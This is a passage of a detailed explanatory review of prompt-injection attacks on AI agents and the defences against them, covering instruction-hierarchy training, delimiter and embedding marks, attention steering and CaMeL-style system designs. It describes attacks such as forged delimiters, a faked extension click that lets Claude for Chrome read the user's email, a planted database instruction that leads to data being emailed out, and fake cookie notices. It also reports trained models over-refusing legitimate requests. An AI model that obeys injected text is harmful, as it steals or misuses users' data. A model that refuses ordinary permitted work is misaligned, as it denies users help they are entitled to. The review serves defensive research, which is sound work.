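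Browser agents read text from even more strangers. Anthropic says that every web page, embedded document, advert and script could contain malicious instructions. An agent that reads thousands of pages can still fail often, even if the success rate per page is low. At 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the contest, an agent that faced 1,000 attacks of similar quality would fail about five times.

An attacker may not need to write an instruction. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but did not check whether the click was real. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code and get the assistant to read the user's email, documents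 and calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode.

Security researchers at Manifold demonstrated the flaw, and their work does not show that criminals had used it. The flaw resembles the forged conversations on the chatbot websites because, in both cases, the software around the model accepted an outsider's action as coming from someone with more authority. A model that resisted every malicious web page would still have carried out the task, because its developer had written the request for the user to make.

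## Trials of defences that teach models which part to obey

Only a software fix can stop attacks like the faked click in Claude for Chrome. In many other attacks, the software labels the text correctly but the model still obeys it. Researchers try to prevent this by training the model on conflicting instructions, marking the source of text more clearly, or changing how the model processes the prompt.

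Trials of these defences can also help explain why models obey the wrong part of a prompt. If labelling the source of each part more clearly makes a model follow instructions in untrusted text less often, the model was probably having trouble telling where text came from. This inference is safe only if nothing but the labels changed, and most researchers change the labels and the training together. They also have to check that the model still follows ordinary requests, because a model could resist every attack by ignoring all instructions.

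### Training on conflicts between roles

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). In the first, the instructions agree. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across different messages, and the model had to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model had to answer as if it had never seen the instruction with less authority, or refuse if it couldn't proceed.

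They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool output as a conflict, even a harmless one. They trained an attacking model to produce injections for search results, rewarding it for confusing the original model. They excluded other tools, password theft and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) from the training data to test whether the training would carry over to them.

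The new model's resistance was up to 63% better than that of a model that had the same training without the hierarchy examples, and up to 34% better on attacks left out of training. Its general abilities were about the same. But it refused legitimate requests more often in two tests, one with harmless questions about the system message and one with innocent requests worded like jailbreaks.

The improvement on jailbreaks is weak evidence that the model had learned an order of authority. Those tests put the jailbreak in the system message, which has the most authority, so a better grasp of the hierarchy can't easily explain why the model resisted it. The model may instead have learned to recognise attacks or to refuse more often. OpenAI used hierarchy training in GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. According to Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, the security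 researcher Johann Rehberger soon found that the training had little effect on common injections.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, tried again with GPT-5 Mini and reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the score each one receives. They rank four roles: system, developer, user and tool. To work out which answers are acceptable, they start with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and go down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role i, then:

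Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

If the developer requires JSON and the user asks for Spanish, for example, the model can follow both instructions and should write JSON in Spanish. If the user asks for plain text, that conflicts with the JSON requirement, so the model should ignore the user's request.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this kind of training can go wrong. The model may fail because the instructions are too difficult, a second model may score its answers wrongly, or the model may learn to refuse everything. The training examples therefore use simple rules, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a short program checks each answer. An attacking model writes the conflicting message and revises it against the current version of the model in training, so the attacks get harder as the model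 improves. Other examples contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer has said is not confidential, and refusing them counts as a failure.

The table shows how often the model resisted the lower-authority instruction. The first three rows come from conversations in which people tried to break earlier OpenAI models.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
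|---|---|---|
| User contradicts system | 84% | 95% |
| User contradicts developer | 83% | 95% |
| Developer contradicts system | 86% | 86% |
| Injections, public benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Injections against agents, OpenAI's own benchmark | 44% | 100% |

The training made user messages less able to override developer and system messages, but it made no difference when the developer message contradicted the system message. Scores on the two injection benchmarks improved by 3 and 56 points, so the benefit depends heavily on which attacks a benchmark contains.

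Scores in science and mathematics did not fall, but the quality of ordinary conversation did. The model's answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 46% to 40%. On harmless requests that resemble the training data, its success rate rose from 79% to 100%. On similar requests from another source, which are a better guide to real use, it fell from 91% to 90%.

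Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the harmless lookalikes. Average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on legitimate requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and the helpfulness score from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can therefore do better on conflict tests by learning a worse rule, so a compliance rate is hard to trust without a matching refusal rate.

Later work extends the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of authority and penalises serious violations more heavily. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) adds conflicts that involve images, which earlier hierarchy training and benchmarks left out.

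### Uneven gains in small models

Yang and colleagues, who defined conflict by logical entailment, also used logic to build training examples. Their software splits a prompt into instructions, and GPT-5 Mini identifies pairs that contradict each other. A solver then finds the set of compatible instructions with the greatest total weight. An instruction's weight is B^(K − A), where A is its level (0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for everything else), K is the number of levels and B is a large number. One system instruction therefore outweighs any number of user instructions, but a user instruction that contradicts nothing stays in the set.

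The researchers made 43,380 examples, about 70% of which contain conflicts. Each example includes one answer that follows the solver's chosen instructions and one that follows an overruled instruction. Of the several training methods they tried, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the first answer to the second, worked best overall. The table shows the scores on conflict tests from *IHEval*.

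| Conflict test | Qwen3-4B | After DPO | Llama 3.1-8B | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about format and content, one turn | 33.5 | 47.6 | 13.8 | 41.9 |
| Identifying a language | 4.5 | 70.7 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Resisting a user's hijack attempt | 13.1 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 30.6 |
| Ignoring instructions in a web page | 1.9 | 36.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Ignoring instructions in Slack data | 1.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

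Qwen's scores on the two tool tests rose greatly after training. But the untrained model scored 39.8 and 80.0 on them when the researchers just had it reason step by step. It could evidently already work out which instruction to follow, so the training may only have taught it to do so without being prompted.

Llama's zeros on the Slack test are uninformative because something other than a conflict of authority was going wrong. Llama scored 92.0 when the tool output contained no instruction, but zero even when the tool output contained an instruction that agreed with the user's.

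The training also lowered scores on some ordinary tasks. With DPO, Llama's score for identifying a language when all the instructions agreed fell from 95.4 to 47.9. Supervised fine-tuning, which only teaches a model to imitate the good answers, cut Llama's score on ordinary one-turn rules from 79.6 to 27.0. The defence protected the system message's formatting rules on both models but tool tasks on only one, and it made Qwen slightly worse at resisting deliberate hijacking by users.

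### Marks that an attacker can type

Hierarchy training relies on role tags that the chat template already contains. A developer who can't retrain a model can instead mark untrusted text inside the prompt. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed one way to do this, called spotlighting, in 2024. The developer puts delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, then uses the prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

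Delimiters and special characters are ordinary text, so an attacker who knows them can type them. For example, a reviewer could write the closing delimiter followed by an instruction that would then seem to lie outside the untrusted passage. Using a random delimiter for each request makes it hard to copy exactly, but that only helps if the model treats a fake one differently.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) measured how much imitating the developer's delimiters helps an attacker. Each prompt had an instruction followed by data, separated by plain-text delimiters, and the attacker could write only in the data. The attack told the model to print a particular word. Llama-7B obeyed the command alone 6% of the time. When the attacker added a fake answer and a fake new instruction, the rate was 29% with unrelated delimiters and 96% with exact copies of the developer's. The most effective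 near copy also reached 96%.

StruQ replaces these delimiters with reserved tokens that only the application can insert. A filter deletes any typed versions of them from the data and repeats until none remain, because deleting one string can join the text on either side into another. The filter also removes pairs of hash marks. One reserved token replaces the hash marks in the original delimiters, and the researchers initially gave it the same meaning for the model as ordinary hash marks. The model may therefore have treated typed hash marks like the reserved token, which would help explain why attackers who used them had some success before the filter removed them.

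The researchers then trained the model on ordinary examples, leaving half unchanged. In a quarter of the examples, they added an unrelated instruction to the data, and in the remaining quarter they also added a fake answer and fake delimiters. The model always had to answer the original instruction.

| Attack | Llama-7B | With StruQ | Mistral-7B | With StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
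| Best near copies | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Search by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Search using the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The success against exact copies is the best evidence for marks that nobody can type, because the filter removes those copies before the model sees them. The training must account for much of the success against near copies, since the filter lets many of them through. StruQ introduced the reserved tokens, the filter and the training together, so the results don't show how much the tokens contributed. Unforgeable marks are not enough, because the last attack in the table, which uses information from inside the model to find an effective string of characters, still worked more than half the time.

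StruQ protects the developer's instruction from anything in the data. Answer quality barely changed, falling by 1.3 points on Mistral and not at all on Llama, but the tests did not include agents.

### Teaching a model which answer is wrong

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute much of StruQ's remaining weakness to its training objective. Let x be a prompt with an injection, y_w the answer to the real instruction and y_l the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimises

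L = −log p(y_w | x),

which makes the right answer more likely but does not directly make the wrong one less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that raising the probability of one may barely affect another. SecAlign uses DPO to deal with both:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability before this training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the comparison with the original model counts. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the wrong one less likely.

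On Llama 3-8B, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Both defences use delimiters to separate the instruction from the data, so most of the improvement from StruQ to SecAlign probably comes from the training objective. Clear delimiters are of limited use if the model isn't trained well enough to act on them.

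For Llama 3, the researchers put the trusted instruction in the system message and the untrusted data in the user message, so the defence taught the model to ignore instructions from users. This suits a program that summarises documents, but not a support assistant that has to do what customers ask.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) solved this by giving untrusted data its own "input" role, so that the user role could carry real instructions. When they applied the original SecAlign method to Llama 3.3-70B in this format, they found a major drawback that the earlier tests had not revealed.

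| Llama 3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

SecAlign stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent almost stopped working. In one test, the user asked a model with a similar flaw to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply. SecAlign's training data always had the injection at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, which in this test was the user's. Wang and colleagues found that models took a related shortcut, giving special authority to whatever came first in the prompt.

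Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and uses the model's own answers as training examples, rather than those of an older model with a different style. The agent completed only 15.5% of the tasks with either change alone, but with both it completed more than the undefended model's 59.8%. This improvement occurred only with Llama 3.3, which often failed to call its tools or called them in endless loops. Three other models' completion rates fell by 1 to 2.1 percentage points after the training.

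Another test checked whether the model had merely learned to skip anything that looks like a command. The researchers gave it sentences containing commands and asked it to reword the sentences without carrying out the commands. The defended model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. It could evidently still read and use the text, as an assistant must with an email full of requests.

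The tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 suggest that resistance to dangerous actions doesn't always extend to milder requests. Injections placed in a tool result succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo, which tests injections aimed at making an agent take actions, but 52.6% of the time on SEP, which tests ordinary instruction-following.

Meta-SecAlign protects the system and user messages from instructions in the input role. It does not protect against malicious users, and Chen and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several untrusted messages. The defence also depends on the developer labelling the data correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give more weight to any text with a privileged tag. Better hierarchy training could therefore make models more vulnerable on the websites where a chatbot plugin puts customers' reviews in the system message.

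### Marking every token

A delimiter marks only the edge of a passage, so the model has to remember the source as it reads on. Architectural methods attach the source to every token. A model begins by converting each token x_j into a list of numbers called an embedding, E(x_j). *Seeing Through Conflicts* credits Wu and colleagues (2024) with adding a separate embedding for each level of authority. If r_j is the token's role and S(r_j) is a list of numbers learned for that role, the model receives

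h_j = E(x_j) + S(r_j).

The model then receives different numbers for the word "delete" in a system message than in a tool output. The attacker chooses the text x_j, but the software sets the mark r_j, so the attacker can't change the mark by rewording the text.

ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding to them. For these tokens, h_j = R E(x_j), where R is a fixed rotation, while instruction tokens keep their ordinary embeddings. Kariyappa and Suh, in a 2025 paper on "augmented intermediate representations", add the role signal to the model's later layers as well, so that it doesn't have to persist from the first layer.

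These designs could cleanly test whether poor source marking causes override, because the words and their order stay the same. But the marks have no effect until the model has learned to use them, so the comparison needs a second model with the same training and no marks. Comparing these designs with the strongest training methods would also show whether marks improve on a good training objective alone. Chen and colleagues could not make this comparison for SecAlign because no official code for segment embeddings was available at the time.

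In Kariyappa and Suh's later study, some models detected a conflict between instructions of different authority but still followed the wrong one. Even perfectly marking the authority of each part of the prompt would not help such models.

### Adjusting the weight of an instruction

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, change how much weight a model gives to each instruction without training it. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which combine information from the tokens in the prompt. A head's output is the sum Σ α_t v_t, where v_t is the information from token t and α_t is how much attention the head pays to it. The method, V-Steer, multiplies each v_t by a further number m_t:

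output = Σ α_t m_t v_t.

With the standard settings, m_t is 3.5 for tokens in the higher-authority instruction, 0.25 for tokens in the conflicting lower-authority one, and 1 for all other tokens. V-Steer first estimates how much each instruction contributes through each head to the first token of the answer. It then adjusts only the heads in which the lower-authority instruction contributes more.

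V-Steer raised Llama 3.1-8B's compliance with the system message from 6.8% to 83.5% on the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. Across three models, compliance rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. Adding a sentence to the system message telling the model to always follow the constraint never raised compliance above 32%. Adjusting only the heads that V-Steer had not selected left Llama at 5.4%, so the selected heads do seem to carry the user's influence.

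Like Balp-Straffon and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues changed the model's internal state directly, but the effect of their method, V-Steer, doesn't show that the models had mistaken the source of the instructions. The researchers choose which words V-Steer strengthens, so the model doesn't need to know who wrote them. V-Steer also works when both instructions are in the same user message. When one instruction came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, V-Steer cut Llama's compliance with the executive from 42.1% to 14.9%. V-Steer therefore changes how much weight the model gives an instruction, whatever the instruction's role.

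The evidence for protection comes mainly from conflicts between system and user instructions. On *IHEval*, Llama's score for single-turn formatting rules rose from 14.5 to 77.1 with V-Steer, but its score against injected tool instructions stayed at zero. As in the Slack test by Yang and colleagues, the model also scored zero when the tool's instruction agreed with the user's, so this result is weak evidence about V-Steer.

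V-Steer also requires identifying the words that make up each instruction. In the *Control Illusion* tests, the researchers located them by matching known text. On one set of conflicts, compliance was 83.5% with this exact matching, but 34.2% when software had to find the two instructions by itself. Strengthening the whole system message and weakening the whole user message worked almost as well, at 82.9%. But this also weakened the question, which is part of the user message, and Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.1 to 57.6. A milder setting limited the loss to 1.9 points and still raised compliance to 60.6%. When the system and user instructions agreed, steering with exact matching lowered the average *IHEval* score by 2 points.

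### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that adaptive attacks can defeat many published defences. Yang and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues, have since reported results on fixed benchmarks. These results are weak evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who knows the defence and keeps trying.

Guo and colleagues tested adaptive attacks by paying 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini on tasks from *IH-Challenge*, such as keeping a PIN secret. Participants could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and those who succeeded at a task shared a bonus, usually $510.

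| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a check on each answer | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training helped, since participants tried harder and succeeded less. The researchers also trained an attacking model against the finished defence, and its success rate climbed steadily as it learned. Having a second copy of the model check each answer slowed the attacker but didn't stop it. These tests used the same simple tasks as the training. The perfect score against injections in the agent tests is less reliable than it looks, because those tests used a fixed set of attacks.

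Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign with the gradient search that had broken StruQ. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against the defended 70B model only 0.5% of the time, but the gradient search succeeded 47.1% of the time. Against the undefended model, the search succeeded 98.1% of the time, so the defence roughly halved its success rate. The search requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can download for Meta-SecAlign but not for a commercial model such as GPT-5. Chen and colleagues say Meta-SecAlign is also vulnerable to other recent adaptive attacks, and conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

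## System designs that limit what each part of the prompt can do

Training makes a model less likely to obey the wrong part of its prompt, but attackers who keep trying still find text that works. Developers can instead assume that some attacks will succeed, and build the surrounding software so that those attacks can't do much harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's email might summarise it badly, but it couldn't forward the user's inbox. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so the attacker can't get around it by rewording the email.

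### How CaMeL works

Much of the work on such designs builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a 3pm meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the notice to that address.
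2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value of the requested type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
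5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a message in the channel contains an instruction to delete the user's files. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything, and the program has no step that deletes files. The attacker could instead give their own address as Bob's new one. The program would then run as planned and send the notice to the attacker. The first three steps, which follow a "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, don't prevent this, but the tags and policies can, for example by denying any message to an address that came from untrusted text.

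CaMeL therefore offers two protections. The fixed program controls which actions can happen, and the policies control what information goes into them. Several of the tests below use only the fixed program.

Both protections assume that the user and the tools are trustworthy, so CaMeL does not stop a malicious user or a deceptive tool description. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no formal proof of security and identifies leaks in how CaMeL tracks information. For instance, a program might change a trusted value only if an email mentions a deadline. The email then influences the value even when the value stays the same, but CaMeL can still treat the value as trusted.

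Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it runs. Their software converts the program into a simplified map of its possible paths and tests each path against rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the failure and tries again. This catches a bad plan before the agent carries out any of it, but because the map is simplified, the check can also reject some safe plans.

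### Security and task completion

CaMeL's security results are mostly very good, but it often completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose its actions one at a time, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL themselves, so the comparison may understate CaMeL's performance.

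In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in teams where one agent delegates work to specialists. They rebuilt AgentDojo for teams and ran 949 attacks on each combination of model and defence, without any security policies. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
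| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made two older models much more resistant to attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL helps that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The lead agent got the data from a database agent, pasted the summary into the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and passed it to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole text as its user's request, so it also followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database and emailed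 the data to an outsider. The lead agent had put untrusted data into a user request, which is the same mistake as pasting a product review into a user message.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels for communicating with each other, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the contents of the data channel.

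On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner wrote the whole program before seeing the data and couldn't later add a step that turned out to be necessary.

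*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. The planner chooses its actions step by step, while the software hides untrusted text in variables. If the planner opens a variable, the software treats everything the planner does next as untrusted and blocks risky tools. The planner can often avoid these restrictions by asking a quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether any of three emails requests a meeting. The yes-or-no answer may be wrong, but it is too short to contain an instruction.

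With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Adding policy checks reduced both figures to zero, so the checks alone were enough to stop the attacks in this test. Hiding the untrusted text mainly helped the agent complete AgentDojo's ordinary tasks under those checks, as these completion rates show.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
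|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than the ordinary agent with checks in every setting except travel, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary tools. FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

One clear negative result comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which tested a CaMeL-style control on five models and found no reduction in attacks that it could distinguish from chance. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which worked at the level of the command shell. Restricting the agent's tools may have achieved so little because a shell command can do almost anything. Developers can't assume that a design keeps its guarantees when adapted to a different kind of agent.

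### Simpler rules

Many applications don't need an agent that can write its own programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, two of which are the dual LLM pattern and the program-writing approach that CaMeL uses. The other four are simpler:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A support chatbot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or to the password page.
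- **Plan, then execute.** The agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. That data can change what goes into a call, but can't add a new one.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice, but can't affect how the agent treats other files.
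- **Context minimisation.** The software turns the user's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply. A customer's demand for a huge discount is then no longer in the prompt.

People who connect ready-made tools to an assistant usually can't redesign it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises them never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data. The rule is easy to break by accident, because even loading an image from a website can send data out. A single tool can also provide all three. For example, one GitHub connector could read issues posted by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

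Willison's rule is a good test for the risk of data theft, but it doesn't cover other kinds of damage. An assistant that can't contact anyone outside the company could still delete an important email on a stranger's instructions.

### Controls for an email assistant

An email assistant breaks Willison's rule almost by definition, so it needs other controls. Suppose an assistant can search a user's mail and calendar, send and delete messages, and save notes for later conversations. Its prompt would have at least seven parts.

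| Part | Who can write to it | Harm its text could cause | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer's staff | Bad behaviour for every user | Review and test every change |
| User's message | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | Actions the user did not intend | Give the assistant no more access than the user has; confirm risky actions |
| Earlier messages | The user and the assistant, or an attacker if the software accepts an edited history | Forged system rules or forged approvals | Authenticated history |
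| Retrieved emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the user's address | Data theft, messages in the user's name, deletions, false information | Source tracking, a quarantined reader, limits on recipients |
| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send an invitation | The same, plus false times and places | Source tracking for each field |
| Tool descriptions | The developer or an outside supplier | A change to every plan the assistant makes | Approve each version before use |
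| Saved notes | The assistant, perhaps after reading a hostile email | False information in later conversations | Keep the original source tag on each note |

Authenticated history means the software can verify who wrote each earlier message. The simplest way to do this is to store the conversation on a server, which would have prevented the forgeries that Kaya and colleagues demonstrated. Source tracking is of little use without authenticated history, because an attacker could forge a user message approving the attack.

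One of the harder requests in the case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting". A fixed plan can ensure that the reply goes only to the sender, but the sender may be the attacker. Their email could get the quarantined model to look for extra confidential details and hide them in the reply as invisible characters, which the user could miss even after reading the draft carefully.

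Tags that record who may read each value are a better protection here. Suppose the draft uses one email that the user, Ann and the sender have all seen, and another that only the user and Ann have seen. The people who may read the draft are those on both lists:

{user, Ann, sender} ∩ {user, Ann} = {user, Ann}.

The sender is not among them, so the software blocks the reply or asks the user, and can name the email that caused the problem. It doesn't need to detect the attack or the invisible characters.

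Asking people to confirm actions works only if it happens rarely, because they stop reading requests that appear constantly. The two-layer defence in *LivePI* (2026) sent only 8 of 899 tool calls to review during ordinary tasks and blocked one.

### Whether to protect the directive most

Deleting the directive does more damage than deleting any other component, so it makes sense to protect it first against accidents. A careless edit or a software bug that cuts off the start of a long prompt can remove the task itself, so the directive is worth keeping under version control and testing automatically.

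It's poor advice against an attacker who can write only to retrieved text. In the job applicant attack, the notification agent received the instruction to message Julie intact and carried it out, but the attacker had added a second instruction. Security work should start with the parts that strangers can write to and the actions those parts can trigger.

### Lost usefulness

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that these designs look practical only because the usual benchmarks are too easy. They wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes and follow a helpful third-party instruction, such as one on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any model. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded.

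We'd expect a score of zero, since every task requires something that a fixed plan rules out. The practical importance of this result depends on how common such tasks are. Li and colleagues count 6 among AgentDojo's 97, while the broader definition used by Costa and colleagues implies about 20. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removed the usual way to proceed when a defence blocks a legitimate step. DRIFT, a design that can revise its plan, completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with three commercial models and kept attack success at about 3% or less.

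Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that most comparisons are unfair. Researchers score a protected agent on what it does without help, but companies often make an unprotected agent ask before every risky action. When nobody can approve actions, an ordinary agent built on o3-mini completes 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES 50.1% and their own PRUDENTIA 59.1%. PRUDENTIA tells the planner the security policies so that it can avoid steps they would block. The argument is strong for companies that already require approvals, but not for those that let their agents act freely.

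Fixed plans can work even for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, though the agents solve considerably fewer tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a response to every situation it could predict, which took an average of 213 lines of code per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts.

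### Tool outputs that should carry authority

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document, as in "complete the tasks on my to-do list". Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks work this way, and FIDES blocks them by design. A rule that tool outputs never have authority is therefore too strict if the software applies it literally. But the authority in these cases still comes from the user, who has extended it to one particular document.

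PRUDENTIA lets users explicitly endorse content. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But the user then also endorses anything hidden in the email, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safe approval screen to future work. An endorsement that covers only certain kinds of action, such as calendar changes, would limit the damage.

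Parts of the same page can also deserve different amounts of trust. Li and colleagues note that a login prompt in a site's own interface is more reliable than the same sentence in a customer review. Kolluri and colleagues used this distinction on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where their software treated the buttons as trusted but hid everything users had posted. No attack succeeded, and the agent never needed approval. But the tasks were only to comment or upvote, so the agent never had to act on the content of a post.

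### False content without instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. Foerster and colleagues call one version of this "branch steering". A plan for using a website often includes a step to close the cookie notice, so they designed an advert that looked like a cookie notice. The quarantined model clicked on it, and the agent went to the attacker's site. The plan was unchanged and the agent followed it correctly. They tested two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model for its opinion, but each failed against some versions of the attack.

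*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that limits where each branch of a plan can lead. COBRA assigns each branch a list of permitted websites and tools, and asks the user for any security-critical value that no trusted source can supply. A fake notice might still get the agent to click, but it couldn't send the agent to a site that isn't on the list.

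Written lies are harder to contain, because an email assistant has to summarise what other people write. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a malicious email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A policy that accepted only trusted text would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from summarising any outside email. Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that only alter text as successful, so the zero for FIDES doesn't mean its summaries were accurate. A system that only blocks unauthorised actions would also let through the false claims of verification that fooled the judges in Gros and Gleave's tests.

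Source tracking can show where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. If an email says that a supplier has changed its bank details, the software can hold the payment and show the user that the new account number came from an email. Someone still has to confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number that didn't come from the same email.
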